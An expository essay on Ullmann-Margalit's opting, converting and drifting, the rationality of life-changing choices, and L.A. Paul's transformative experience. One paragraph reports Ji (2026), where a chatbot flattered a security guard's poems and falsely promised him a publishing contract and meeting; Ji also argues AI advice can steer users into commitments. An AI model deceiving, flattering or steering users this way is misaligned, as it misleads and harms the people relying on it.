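# Edna Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions: opting, converting and drifting

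## Opting, converting and drifting: three ways into a life-changing decision

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "big decision" to mean a choice that changes the person who makes it. Someone who emigrates for good or has a first child, for example, may end up with different beliefs and desires. Decision theory, the mathematical account of rational choice that economists and philosophers share, values an option according to what the chooser believes and wants. Ullmann-Margalit thought this works well for most decisions but fails for big ones, because they can change the beliefs and desires it relies on. The American philosopher L.A. Paul later made a closely related problem widely known as "transformative experience."

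Ullmann-Margalit (1946–2010) worked for many years at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she helped found the Center for the Study of Rationality and directed it for a time. She first distinguished opting, converting and drifting in *Opting*, published in the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin. She returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2005), a nineteen-page discussion paper for the Jerusalem center. Cambridge University Press published the essay under the same title in 2006, with a dedication to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who had died in 2004 and whose conversations with her in Jerusalem had prompted part of it. Avishai Margalit and Cass Sunstein reprinted it in *Normal Rationality* (2017), a posthumous collection of her papers. The wording and some of the examples changed between the Berlin and Cambridge versions.

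### Small, middle-sized and big

Standard decision theory ranks options by their expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the person wants an outcome. If option A can lead to outcomes 1 to n, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, then

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and the rational choice is the option with the highest total. Suppose a shopper can drive to a market that has fresh fish on six days out of ten. Fish for dinner is worth 10 to her, coming home with only vegetables is worth 2, and a certain but dull supermarket dinner is worth 6. The market comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, which beats 6, so she should drive. If the market had fish on only four days in ten, the sum would fall to 5.2 and she should stay with the supermarket. The calculation is easy because her liking for fish supplies the numbers, and she will like fish as much at dinner as she did when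 she set out.

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large, where other laws apply. In Berlin she suggested that decision theory relates to middle-sized, ordinary decisions, and in *Big Decisions* she added "and to them only". Oxford University Press's 2021 blog post *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* illustrates middle-sized and small decisions with grocery shopping. Planning the week's groceries is a middle-sized decision, made with stable tastes and a fair idea of prices. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, and deliberating about it would make no sense.

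Her own example is a bowl of identical sweets from which one may take only one. Anybody would rather have a sweet than none, but there is no reason to take one sweet over another, so if choosing means choosing for a reason, nobody can choose. She calls what people do instead picking, a term from *Picking and Choosing*, her 1977 paper with Morgenbesser. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) reviews the cases in which that paper defends picking as rational. The options may really be alike, as with cans on a shelf, or only look alike, as with two doors, one of which hides a treasure. A traveller who could compare hotels may also sensibly book one without comparing, to save effort.

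The two doors show why "small" is an awkward word, as Ullmann-Margalit concedes. A decision is small in her sense when preferences are evenly balanced, however much is at stake, and big because of what it does to the chooser. The comparison with physics makes these two scales look like one. A person could in principle face a life-changing choice with no preference either way. Ben-Menahem notes that the 1977 paper already ends with the thought that people may pick, rather than choose, the things that make them who they are, in which case the same decision would be both small and big.

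### The four features of opting

Ullmann-Margalit considers only personal decisions, those critical to how the chooser's own life continues. She excludes a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's decision to pass a death sentence. These are as big as any, but the statesman and the judge act in an official role, and the lives at stake are mostly other people's. She calls one way of facing a big personal decision "opting", and the Berlin essay gives it four features.

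The first is that the alternatives are likely to transform the person. Ullmann-Margalit starts with loose expressions such as "life project" and "inner core", then says more precisely that someone who opts is likely to change significantly in both beliefs and utilities. Every choice changes a person a little, and growing older is partly the sum of these small changes, but opting makes a sharp break. The change must also come from the person's own move. An accident, a death in the family, a stock-market crash or a call-up to war may change someone just as much, but nobody opts for them. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, remarks that Ullmann-Margalit does not separate the act of choosing from the events that follow it, and reads her as holding that the events transform the person. On this reading, raising a child transforms the parent, and the decision to have one only leads to those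 events. The Berlin wording, in which a person "emerges" from the opting situation different, leaves slightly more room for the view that choosing itself transforms the person.

Second, opting is irrevocable. In a strict sense every act is, since one can lower a raised arm but cannot undo having raised it. In the everyday sense, most acts can be reversed with some effort or expense: people apologise, pay compensation or return what they bought. The opter, however, reaches a point after which going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Ullmann-Margalit adds a more important conceptual point, that if opting changes the core of the person, it may be meaningless to speak of going back. An emigrant can move home and still not recover the outlook she left with. This kind of irrevocability follows from the first feature and holds however easy the journey back is.

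The third feature is awareness, which Ullmann-Margalit breaks into two beliefs. To be opting, a person must believe that she has to make a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives. She must also believe that this choice will affect her core and that she cannot revoke it.

The fourth feature of opting is what the Berlin essay describes as the shadow presence of the rejected option. Ullmann-Margalit is not sure that it is a separate feature, since it may simply follow from the other three. Usually an option ceases to exist for a person who has turned it down, and most lives could be described fairly well without mentioning the options the person rejected. After opting, the rejected life remains part of the person's story, and the person may even judge their actual life against it. In the 2006 version, as Ben-Menahem quotes it, the choice not made "casts a lingering shadow". Ben-Menahem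 interprets the image as ambivalence, though Ullmann-Margalit does not use the word.

The Berlin essay's examples of opting include King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and the biblical Ruth, who left Moab to follow her mother-in-law Naomi to Bethlehem. Others are the socialist Zionists who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become the New Jews of their ideals, defectors from the Eastern bloc, a Nicaraguan priest torn between his order and a post in the Sandinista government, and a young person gifted enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. In the notes to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit adds the old parable of Heracles choosing between two paths in life, and a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become so boring once they had theirs. Edward's case is close to the limit she sets, since abdication is an official act,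 but it qualifies because of its effect on his own life.

These cases are of two kinds. The young pianist must choose between two new lives, which Ullmann-Margalit writes as opting (A, B). Ruth's choice was between a new life and the one she already had in Moab, which is opting (Yes, No). Even a No may change things, because someone who decides against emigrating goes on living at home with the rejected life in mind.

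### Converting

She offers all her examples tentatively because of the awareness condition. If a person lacks either of the two beliefs it requires, the case is no longer one of opting, although the outward events may be exactly the same.

A person converts when she knows her life is about to change but does not believe she has a choice. She typically feels a strong sense of compulsion. Afterwards she condemns the life she has left as wrong or wicked, whereas an opter, who chose between two viable lives, may miss the one she turned down. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether Tolstoy was opting when he made his final move to live as a peasant among peasants, and whether the Apostles were opting when they left their families and possessions to follow Jesus. She suspects that a closer look would show they were converts, but she does not insist on this.

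Converting, in her sense, need not be religious. In both versions she borrows the psychologist William James's list of things that could bring about a conversion, which includes love, ambition, revenge and patriotism, and she mentions conversions into and away from communism. The notes to *Big Decisions* point to the memoirs of Whittaker Chambers and Arthur Koestler, who each became a communist and later left communism. Their lives are hard to reconcile with her statement that converting is largely irrevocable, unless "irrevocable" is meant conceptually, in the sense that leaving the party does not turn someone into a person who never joined.

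A person can change religion without converting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Her examples are the many Jews who became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, such as the poet Heinrich Heine and the composer Gustav Mahler, or to give their children more opportunities, as Felix Mendelssohn's father Abraham did. She classes some of these changes as ordinary decisions and a few as opting. Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever does better to bet that God exists than that he doesn't, belongs with them, because Pascal wanted to bring people to the Catholic faith by reasoning rather than through an experience like St Paul's.

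We expect an opter to have reasons, just as we expect a shopper to, whereas conversion is usually driven more by causes and motives. Ullmann-Margalit therefore treats opting as part of the study of decision making, and converting as closely related but outside it. Opting is troublesome for her because it belongs to that study yet replaces a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires against which we judge that person's actions rational.

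### Drifting, and the view from outside

In drifting, the person lacks the other belief. She knows that she is making decisions but sees none of them as big at the time. She carries on with her life one step at a time, and it appears only in retrospect that a certain series of steps settled its shape. The German summary at the head of the Berlin essay uses *Getriebenwerden*, "being driven", which makes the drifter sound more helpless than the definition does, since she makes decisions repeatedly.

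Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann as evidence that people drift into life-changing situations. Their *Decision Making* (1977) reported that small, growing commitments can lock someone into a career or a marriage without any definite decision. It also cited a study that found the same pattern among lawbreakers, many of whom never decided on a life of crime. Ullmann-Margalit adds drug addiction as another example. She also thinks the heroine of Theodor Fontane's *Effi Briest* drifts into her brief, ambiguous affair with Major Crampas, which has catastrophic consequences, while Tolstoy's Anna Karenina opts for hers.

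A fourth combination is possible in principle, in which the person believes neither that she has a choice nor that a major change is under way. Ullmann-Margalit does not name it. There may be little to classify, since the person sees neither a decision nor a turning point.

The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Two people may defect from the same country in the same month, one after weighing the matter for a year and the other because he felt that he could do nothing else. Opting and converting differ in whether the person feels they have a choice and in how they judge their old life. Both depend on how the person sees the situation, so knowing that someone defected or emigrated isn't enough to tell which it was. With drifting, an outsider may see more clearly than the person involved. A well-informed friend may recognize an affair as the first step towards an irreversible change,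 while the person having it sees only separate afternoons. Ullmann-Margalit would call some such cases self-deception, because the drifter ignores features of the situation that would show what it is.

She ends the Berlin essay by speculating that people find pure opting hard to face and have ways of avoiding it. They may break the decision into small reversible steps, which she thinks reasonable where possible, or pretend to themselves that it is an ordinary decision. They may also arrange their thoughts so that one alternative comes to seem inevitable, and the case then begins to verge on conversion. If she is right, the person's own testimony does not settle the question either, because someone who reports that there was no other way may have made some effort to see it like that.

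Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies the three terms to people who take advice about their lives from AI systems. Someone who accepts an AI's ranking of career paths, or its view of which profession suits her, appears to be opting. Ji argues that the system may already have framed one future as the realistic or responsible one before she had time to test it (conversion), or that rankings and institutional momentum may have led her into a commitment without her noticing (drift). Ji's opening case is a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to a meeting at which nobody appeared. That is plain deception, as Ji more or less allows. The second case fits the thesis better. A student takes up computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while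 AI is also unsettling the field's entry-level jobs. Both cases are illustrations, and Ji does not measure how often advice has this effect. Ji also redefines conversion as entering a new life through coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's convert only feels that there is no alternative. The Apostles, as she presents them, fit her definition although nobody forced them, and her converts need not have suffered any wrong.

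## Ullmann-Margalit's case that opting lies beyond rational choice

In the Berlin essay, Ullmann-Margalit argues that people who opt may not be choosing rationally in the usual sense, even if they deliberate with all the care one would expect. She starts from the expectation that people will be at their most rational when they opt, because so much is at stake. They should gather more evidence than usual, compare the alternatives more carefully and examine their own wishes more thoroughly.

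She takes her account of rational action from the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster. On this account a person acts rationally if the act is the best way to satisfy her desires given her beliefs. She must also have formed those beliefs on a suitable amount of evidence, and neither her beliefs nor her desires may contradict one another. Ullmann-Margalit imagines a conscientious, fully informed opter who does all this, and who also takes into account what he believes about his own future under each option. Nobody could do better. But some time later he is a changed person, and her argument turns on that change:

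1. An act is rational or irrational only relative to a person's beliefs and desires, which together make up the rationality base.
2. Opting replaces that base, so the person has one base before the choice and a different one after it.
3. The two bases may give different verdicts on the same choice.
4. The choice concerns both, because the present self makes it and the later self lives with it.
5. There is therefore no single base from which to judge whether the choice was rational.

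A decision theorist can object to step 4. By Elster's definition, the beliefs and desires that count are those the person has when she acts, so the earlier base is the right one. Ullmann-Margalit agrees that the opter has nothing else to go on, but she calls this "the prison of his present rationality base". A shopper who likes fish will still like it at dinner, but an opter's present desires may be a poor guide to the life she is about to lead. Chang denies that such cases raise any difficulty for the standard theory.

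### Three levels of change

Decision theory has no trouble with everyday changes of belief, so Ullmann-Margalit has to explain why opting is different. She distinguishes three levels at which a rationality base can change. The top level consists of the canons of rationality, general principles such as "maximize expected utility". The historian of science Thomas Kuhn was concerned with this level when he asked whether a scientific revolution can be rational if the two sides follow different standards. The bottom level consists of the particular probabilities and utilities a person assigns. The middle level is how the person arrives at those numbers: how they organize their experience, what they notice, and what they treat as evidence for what.

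Decision theory can deal with many changes at the bottom level. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a rule for them, under the name "probability kinematics". Suppose an experience changes how confident someone is of a proposition E. Her new confidence in any other proposition A is then

P_new(A) = P_old(A given E) × P_new(E) + P_old(A given not-E) × P_new(not-E)

Suppose a woman considering a job abroad thinks there is a 0.5 chance that rents there are high. She puts the chance that she will have to share a flat at 0.8 if rents are high and 0.2 if they are not, which makes 0.5 overall. A letter from a colleague then raises her confidence in high rents to 0.9, so the chance of sharing becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. She needs only one new number because the letter has not changed the 0.8 and the 0.2, which express how her belief about sharing depends on her belief about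 rents. Ullmann-Margalit argues that a change of this kind preserves the structure of the old beliefs, so anyone who knows the old numbers and the new one can calculate the result.

She places opting at the middle level because too many values change at once, and so do the connections between them. She compares the result to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase turns into two faces although no line has moved. A new parent, for example, may not only value quiet evenings more, but also start to notice how fast cars drive down his street and see a colleague's long hours as neglect rather than ambition. Jeffrey's rule can't predict this, because the conditional probabilities it relies on have changed too. The parent's canons of rationality, however, can stay the same. He may maximize expected utility as faithfully as before, but with numbers he now arrives at differently.

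As Ullmann-Margalit describes it, Jeffrey's rule is about belief, so a change in basic desires would fall outside it even without a gestalt switch. But she assumes that opting causes such a switch and offers no evidence that emigrants or new parents go through one. Her conclusion holds for opting as she defines it, but how many real decisions it covers depends on how deeply and unpredictably people change.

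### The man who feared becoming boring

Ullmann-Margalit's argument contains two difficulties, which she does not separate. One is the prediction problem, which she stresses in the Berlin essay. The opter knows that each option will bring a new rationality base but cannot tell what it will be or feel like, and Ullmann-Margalit calls it "unknown and unknowable". She returns to the problem in *Big Decisions*, where she writes, in a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, that the opter does not know her own future personality, which makes opting "a gamble on one's future self". If ignorance were the only difficulty, a good enough forecast would remove it.

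A footnote in the 2006 essay describes a case in which accurate prediction did not remove the difficulty. The man who hesitated to have children, for fear of becoming as boring as his friends, eventually had a child. In time he became just as boring as they were, but he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person knew what preferences New Person would have and did not want to have them, but New Person seems to have approved of them.

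In the conflict problem, Old Person and New Person rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose Old Person gives a lively life without children a value of 8 and a dull life as a father a value of 3, while New Person would give them 4 and 9. Suppose also that both outcomes are certain, so there are no probabilities to estimate. Staying childless is better by Old Person's values and having the child is better by New Person's, and expected utility theory has no rule for choosing which values to use. More information would not help the person deciding, because he already knows the outcomes and both sets of values.

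Ullmann-Margalit suggests that second-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer) are crucial to understanding the story. They explain why Old Person's reluctance was more than a taste for evenings out, but they do not settle the matter, since each self approves of its own preferences. She asks whether he opted "right" and leaves the question open, adding only "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

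The story is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether the man foresaw that he would be happy. If his happiness surprised him, part of his difficulty was predicting how he would feel. But the conflict does not depend on that, since he could have known that he would be a happy father and still not have wanted to be someone whom such a life makes happy.

The terms "Old Person" and "New Person" may suggest that one man has literally replaced another. Ben-Menahem reads the argument in roughly this way, as a doubt about whether the earlier and later values belong to the same person. In another note in *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit refers to the British philosopher Derek Parfit's work on rationality and personal identity, but says she prefers to speak of "personality identity". This suggests a weaker reading, in which the father is still the man who signed his old lease and only his personality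 has changed. The weaker reading is enough for her argument, because two sets of preferences can conflict whether or not they belong to one person.

Ben-Menahem also questions how sharp the break is. She draws on *Ambivalence* (2016), in which the philosopher Hili Razinsky argues that people ordinarily hold conflicting attitudes at once and that this is part of being rational. A man who dreads becoming like his friends but has a child anyway may already have wanted some of what they had. His new preferences would then have grown out of attitudes he already held, and he would have had his own reasons for the choice. Ben-Menahem offers this as a partial explanation that fits some cases better than others. It fits a father who hesitated for a long time better than someone whose new values had no place in the old life.

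### Whether reasons can support a whole framework

*Big Decisions* contains a further argument that is not in the Berlin essay. Ullmann-Margalit writes that reasons always come from within some framework, so they cannot justify the choice of the framework itself. Any justification of deduction would have to use deduction, and moral reasons cannot justify the choice to be moral, because they only count for someone who has already made it. She concludes that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". She adds that these cannot really be choices, which follows from her view that choosing means choosing for a reason.

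This argument is hard to fit with the three levels. Its examples are the canons of morality, logic and rationality, which belong to the top level, but in the Berlin essay the opter keeps her canons. Ruth, for example, did not adopt a new logic when she left Moab. The argument would apply to her only if a way of life were like a logic in that all her reasons for or against it came from inside it.

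Ben-Menahem rejects the resemblance, and she finds the same argument in the philosopher Menachem Fisch's *Creativity Undecided* (2017). She agrees that people often make big decisions with insufficient reasons or none, but not that they have to. She says the argument treats a person's deepest beliefs as the axioms of a deductive system, from which everything else follows and which nothing inside the system can test. Real beliefs have no such structure. There is no method for telling where one belief ends and the next begins, and people often discover that a commitment they thought fundamental was shallow.

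Ben-Menahem's alternative model is science, where researchers test a theory by its consequences and amend or replace it if it keeps failing. People lose faith in communism or kibbutz life in much the same way. They rarely question the foundations of these commitments until they see where they have led. Judging the results to be bad is a value judgment, but Ben-Menahem sees no reason why people could not make it rationally from within their existing outlook.

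This is a good answer to the claim that fundamental commitments are immune to reasons. It helps the opter less, because the disillusioned communist has already seen the results, while someone deciding whether to join has not. Ben-Menahem does give one example in which the reason comes before the change. A contented meat eater learns how much environmental damage cattle farming does, gives up meat, and later leaves a religion that demands animal sacrifice. But the new fact moves him only because he already cares about the environment, so his old base can justify at least the first step. The example shows that some large changes need no leap between bases, but it doesn't settle what to say about those that do.

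### Reasonable, or at least not mad

Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational. A person is irrational only if they fail to follow a rational way of doing something, and there may be no rational way to opt. She also notes that "rational" can mean optimal, reasonable or, most weakly, not mad. She argues against the claim that a person can opt optimally, leaves open whether they can opt reasonably, and is confident that they need not be mad to opt.

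Ullmann-Margalit does suggest one reasonable strategy, which is to approach the big decision through smaller, reversible steps. A woman for whom marrying a particular man would be opting can live with him first, to get some sense of her future life and of herself as his wife. An academic who is offered a chair in a country she has never seen can ask to teach there for a term, then perhaps spend a year there with her family before deciding. Ullmann-Margalit expects that the final decision will then probably no longer look like opting. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), she includes the "reduction" of a hard choice to an easier one among the devices people use more generally, alongside escape and second-order strategies.

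Villiger and de Vries (2025), in *Breaking Up Rationally*, propose a five-level procedure for deciding whether to leave a long-term partner. The fourth level is to split the decision into smaller ones, after the person has considered moral values, tried to imagine the outcome from similar past experiences, and looked at how the change turned out for others. At least the first of the smaller decisions should not itself be transformative. For example, a couple might take a break from each other before deciding whether to separate.

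As Ullmann-Margalit says, the strategy isn't always available. Nobody can have a child for a trial period. Even when it is available, it helps more with the prediction problem than with the conflict problem. A year abroad teaches the academic what life there is like, but it may also begin to change what she wants, and then the person who makes the final decision is already partly the New Person. A series of small steps that ends in a new life also looks much like drifting, except that she takes the steps deliberately, knowing what they may lead to.

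Taking small steps knowingly is also more honest than drifting in self-deception or making one alternative seem inevitable, the two evasions Ullmann-Margalit suspects. She thinks we may be badly equipped for opting because it is so rare that we can learn little from our own past or other people's. In a note to the 2006 essay, she observes that marrying is rare in one life but very common across a population, which weakens her point about other people.

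### How people make such decisions

Ullmann-Margalit says little about how people actually behave. She had heard that they handle big decisions more carelessly than ordinary ones, but did not know how good the evidence was. The notes to *Big Decisions* include a story about the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, who was using a balance sheet of pros and cons to decide whether to move to another university. Halfway through, Ellsworth saw that it was "not coming out right" and that she would have to find some pluses for the other side. She evidently already had a preference, and the balance sheet helped her discover it.

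The same note cites a 2006 report in *Science* by the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues on "deliberation without attention". They found that people choosing among complex products did better after a distraction than after careful thought. Ullmann-Margalit relays the resulting advice to stop thinking and go with what feels right, but her argument does not depend on it.

Later tests have cast doubt on the finding. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, gave 399 psychology students descriptions of four cars and four apartments, each with twelve good or bad features. Each student made one choice after thinking it over and the other after three minutes of word puzzles. They chose the option with the most good features 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the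 researchers combined 61 results from this and earlier studies, distraction seemed to have a small benefit (0.15 standard deviations), but significant benefits appeared only in the less precise studies, and the estimate fell to 0.02 after a correction for unpublished results. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, tested 822 people and found the effect in two experiments but not in a third. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that publications on the theory have slowly declined since 2011, while citations have kept rising.

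Even a solid finding would have had little bearing on opting. These experiments need a correct answer, which the researchers get by counting each apartment's good features, but in opting, the choice itself may change what counts as a good feature.

A group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin has studied life-changing decisions directly. Shahar Hechtlinger, Christin Schulze, Christina Leuker and Ralph Hertwig published a framework for them in *American Psychologist* in 2024, using examples from books, news articles, online forums and personal accounts. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025) lists the five dimensions they identified, each with a simple strategy that people might use:

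| What makes the decision hard | A simple strategy |
|---|---|
| Conflicting values | Count the reasons for and against without weighting them |
| Change of self | Choose as one's ideal self would |
| Not knowing how the outcome will feel | Learn from people who have been through it |
| Irreversibility | Test the waters with small, reversible steps |
| Risk | Move gradually while limiting possible harm |

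The second and third rows correspond closely to the conflict and prediction problems, and testing the waters is the same as Ullmann-Margalit's small-step strategy. In Unraveling Behavior's podcast interview *Shahar Hechtlinger*, Hechtlinger illustrates it with Christine Blasey Ford, who accused a US Supreme Court nominee of sexual assault. Blasey Ford began with an anonymous message to a newspaper's tip line and then wrote to a senator, revealing a little more each time. Her identity then became public without her consent, so reversible steps can fail when other people control what happens next.

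The framework proposes strategies but includes no data on how often people use them. Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze (2025) measured this in *How people make the most important decisions in their lives*, which reports five studies across the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. For the UK study, they asked a representative sample of about a thousand people to report big decisions from the previous two years. The most common concerned family, relationships, moving and work. Participants described how they had decided and how they would advise someone else to make the same decision. Most had used simple strategies, often ones that involve no trade-offs, but most recommended weighing the advantages of each option against its drawbacks.

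Across the five countries, people relied mainly on simple strategies for their own decisions. The gap between practice and advice appeared only in the Western countries, so the researchers concluded that the ideal of maximizing is a cultural belief. If so, Ullmann-Margalit's initial expectation that big decisions call for extra calculation may be less universal than it seems. She had met people who rejected it and thought that such decisions deserved an intuitive leap.

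Many of the reported decisions, such as changing jobs or moving within the country, may not be opting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. She thought that a person might never have to opt, whereas Hechtlinger and her colleagues found transformative decisions to be common. They also found that people who had used simple strategies were as satisfied with the outcome as those who had deliberated at length. This counts against the idea that big decisions need elaborate calculation to turn out well, although people chose their own strategies and may have used the simple ones for easier decisions. In the interview Hechtlinger says that neither group had many regrets, and speculates that people find ways to justify what they cannot undo. The reports of satisfaction also come from the later self, and the man who feared becoming boring would have reported being satisfied too.

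## L.A. Paul's case: choosing an experience one cannot imagine

Ullmann-Margalit's opter cannot foresee what he will come to want. L.A. Paul starts from a simpler kind of ignorance, about what a new experience is like. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that this ignorance alone prevents people from making some of their biggest decisions in the way they think they should. Her main example is having a first child, also the subject of Paul (2015), *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*.

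### Learning something new and becoming someone new

In Paul's terms, an experience is "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is "personally transformative" if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. A transformative experience, strictly speaking, is both.

Paul illustrates the first kind of change with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room since birth and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her. Even if someone had promised her joy, she would not have known what joy at seeing red is like.

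Someone who tastes Vegemite, the Australian spread, for the first time also learns something she couldn't have learned from any description, but the experience rarely changes anyone's life. Chang imagines the opposite case, a pill that scrambles a person's brain and so changes who she is, whatever taking it feels like.

Paul's argument needs both kinds of change. If the experience were not new, the person could imagine it and decide how much she would like it. If it did not change her, little would depend on getting the choice right, since she could try it and move on. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, also claims that people acquire new values by learning what an experience is like. A mother may put her child before her career, for example, because she has found out what it is like to love the child. This claim is partly empirical, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive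 Science treats as an open question whether the new knowledge must come before the new values.

### The argument about having a child

Paul imagines a couple with the health and money to have a child. They do what guides for prospective parents recommend, which is to picture their future with a child and without one and choose the life that seems better. She argues that they cannot choose rationally in this way:

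1. The choice should rest on what each life would be like for the person choosing.
2. Having a first child is unlike any earlier experience, so nobody can know beforehand what it will be like for them.
3. A person who does not know what an outcome will be like cannot give it a value, even an approximate one.
4. Decision theory needs a value for each outcome.
5. A choice made on this basis is therefore not rational, whether the couple have a child or not.

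Paul presents step 1 only as the way people in modern Western societies expect to decide. Before contraception was widely available, many people simply had children. Others wanted an heir or more help on the farm, and a couple with such reasons could still choose rationally. Step 3 allows for lucky guesses. Someone may expect to love being a parent and turn out to be right, even though she had no good grounds for expecting it.

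The conclusion also applies to people who stay childless because they treasure their lazy weekends. Paul accepts that when people who cannot have children grieve because of a belief about what parenthood would have been like for them, their grief is not rational. She does not think such grief is wrong or blameworthy.

### Why this is worse than ordinary risk

The shopper who drove to the market knew every utility (*u*) in the formula for expected utility and was uncertain only whether there would be fish. Decision theorists also have rules for people who do not know the probabilities. Suppose a diner values a plain steak at 6, good seafood at 9 and bad seafood at 1, and has no idea how good the kitchen is. Under the cautious "maximin" rule, he chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the steak. Under the optimistic "maximax" rule, he chooses the option with the best possible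 outcome, which is the seafood.

Both rules work because the diner has eaten steak and seafood before. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use either rule to choose by taste between Vegemite and marmalade, because the visitor has no number to put in for Vegemite. Paul thinks prospective parents are in the same position.

They might hope to decide on other grounds, such as cost or the wish to pass on their genes. Paul replies that the unknown value could "swamp" the known ones. If these other considerations favour having a child by 3 points, but living as a parent could be worth anything from −10 to +10, the 3 points do not settle the choice.

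### Revelation

Paul responds by changing what the choice is about. In a passage of the book quoted by The Marginalian (2017), she advises people "to choose based on whether we want to discover who we’ll become". She calls this discovery revelation. Bykvist (2015) explains in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, that revelation is supposed to be valuable whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. A woman can know before having a child whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like, so she can base her decision on how much she values finding out.

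She can also rationally say no. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes people who decide against children as choosing to keep their current lives and selves. Their choice need not mean that they fail to see what is good for them, even if they would have been happier as parents.

This is an odd account of why people have children. People generally want to love and bring up a child, or to have a family, and few would say that they want to find out who they will become. Paul's own paper describes prospective parents as hoping for a fuller and happier life, whereas a miserable parenthood would satisfy their curiosity just as well. Paul can answer that revelation is advice about how to choose, not a description of how people do choose. Even as advice it seems incomplete. *Choosing to be changed* objects that a choice based only on revelation leaves out moral reasons and the person's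 "practical identity", roughly the commitments she already lives by.

Villiger (2024), in a survey of the debate that shares the title of Paul's book, *Transformative Experience*, reports that revelation has won little support and gives three reasons. First, if an unknown experience can swamp every other value, it can also swamp the value of discovery. Second, if discovery is valuable because of how it feels, that value is as unknowable as the rest. Third, revelation does not help someone who must choose between two new lives, like Ullmann-Margalit's young pianist, who will make a discovery either way. The first objection is especially damaging because it uses Paul's own argument against her solution.

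### How Paul differs from Ullmann-Margalit

| | Opting | Transformative experience |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Core beliefs and desires | Knowledge of what an experience is like, and core preferences |
| Must the experience be new? | No | Yes |
| Must the choice be irrevocable? | Yes | Usually is, but the strict definition does not mention it |
| Must the person know what is at stake? | Yes | No |
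| Advice | Take small, reversible steps where possible | Decide whether one wants the discovery |

Paul's cases differ from Ullmann-Margalit's most clearly in requiring that the experience be new. The man who feared becoming boring had seen what happened to his friends, and Ullmann-Margalit's question about him would remain even if he could have imagined fatherhood perfectly. A mother considering a second child already knows what it is like to have a child, so Paul's argument has much less force for her. She could still be opting if a second child would change her core beliefs and desires for good.

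Paul and Ullmann-Margalit are closer on irrevocability. Paul observes that some choices only seem reversible, because a person can undo the action but not the effect of the experience. Ullmann-Margalit makes much the same point when she says that an emigrant can move home without recovering their old outlook.

Paul's concept also covers experiences that nobody chooses. Villiger describes how the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd have applied it to illness, and to gradual changes in which no single experience is transformative. Falling ill would not count as opting, and a gradual change that came from a person's own small decisions would be drifting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a relationship that begins with a smile and a coffee and decades later has changed both people.

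Ullmann-Margalit's small steps would give people some of the experience Paul says people lack. But if the academic's trial term abroad is itself the new experience, she has to choose it without knowing what it will be like, although a trial is less risky.

Paul says little about the earlier essay. She cites *Big Decisions* in two footnotes to her paper on having a child. In one, she cites it to support the idea that an experience can replace a person's core preferences. In the other, after raising the possibility that having a child makes a parent value a life she would earlier have rated badly, she writes that the essay "discusses related issues". In her 2019 replies, Paul calls Krister Bykvist one of the founders of the contemporary discussion of personal transformation, and her note to that remark lists Ullmann-Margalit's essay beside works by Bykvist and Parfit.

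Paul credits Ullmann-Margalit on personal change and draws on Jackson and the American philosopher David Lewis for the limits of imagination. Villiger considers the connection between these two topics Paul's main innovation. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Ullmann-Margalit's work remains underappreciated, although Paul and others have cited it.

### Chang's objections

Chang disputes the inference that someone who doesn't know what parenthood will be like can't assign it a value. She argues that hardly anyone is completely ignorant of what it will be like. Raising a child draws on many abilities that a prospective parent has already used. Records of how others have responded to parenthood would show which kinds of experience it can be, such as thrilling or boring, and the prospective parent has probably had experiences of those kinds. She can also ask parents who resemble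 her. On Chang's view, she would have no basis for a judgment only if the experience used an ability no human has ever had, as becoming a vampire might. Otherwise she can assign at least a rough value, since she knows that having a child is not as bad as being boiled in oil.

This is a good answer to the claim that no value can be assigned, but a rough value may be too imprecise to settle the choice. If a woman values her present life at 6, knowing that the value of parenthood lies between 2 and 10 does not help her much.

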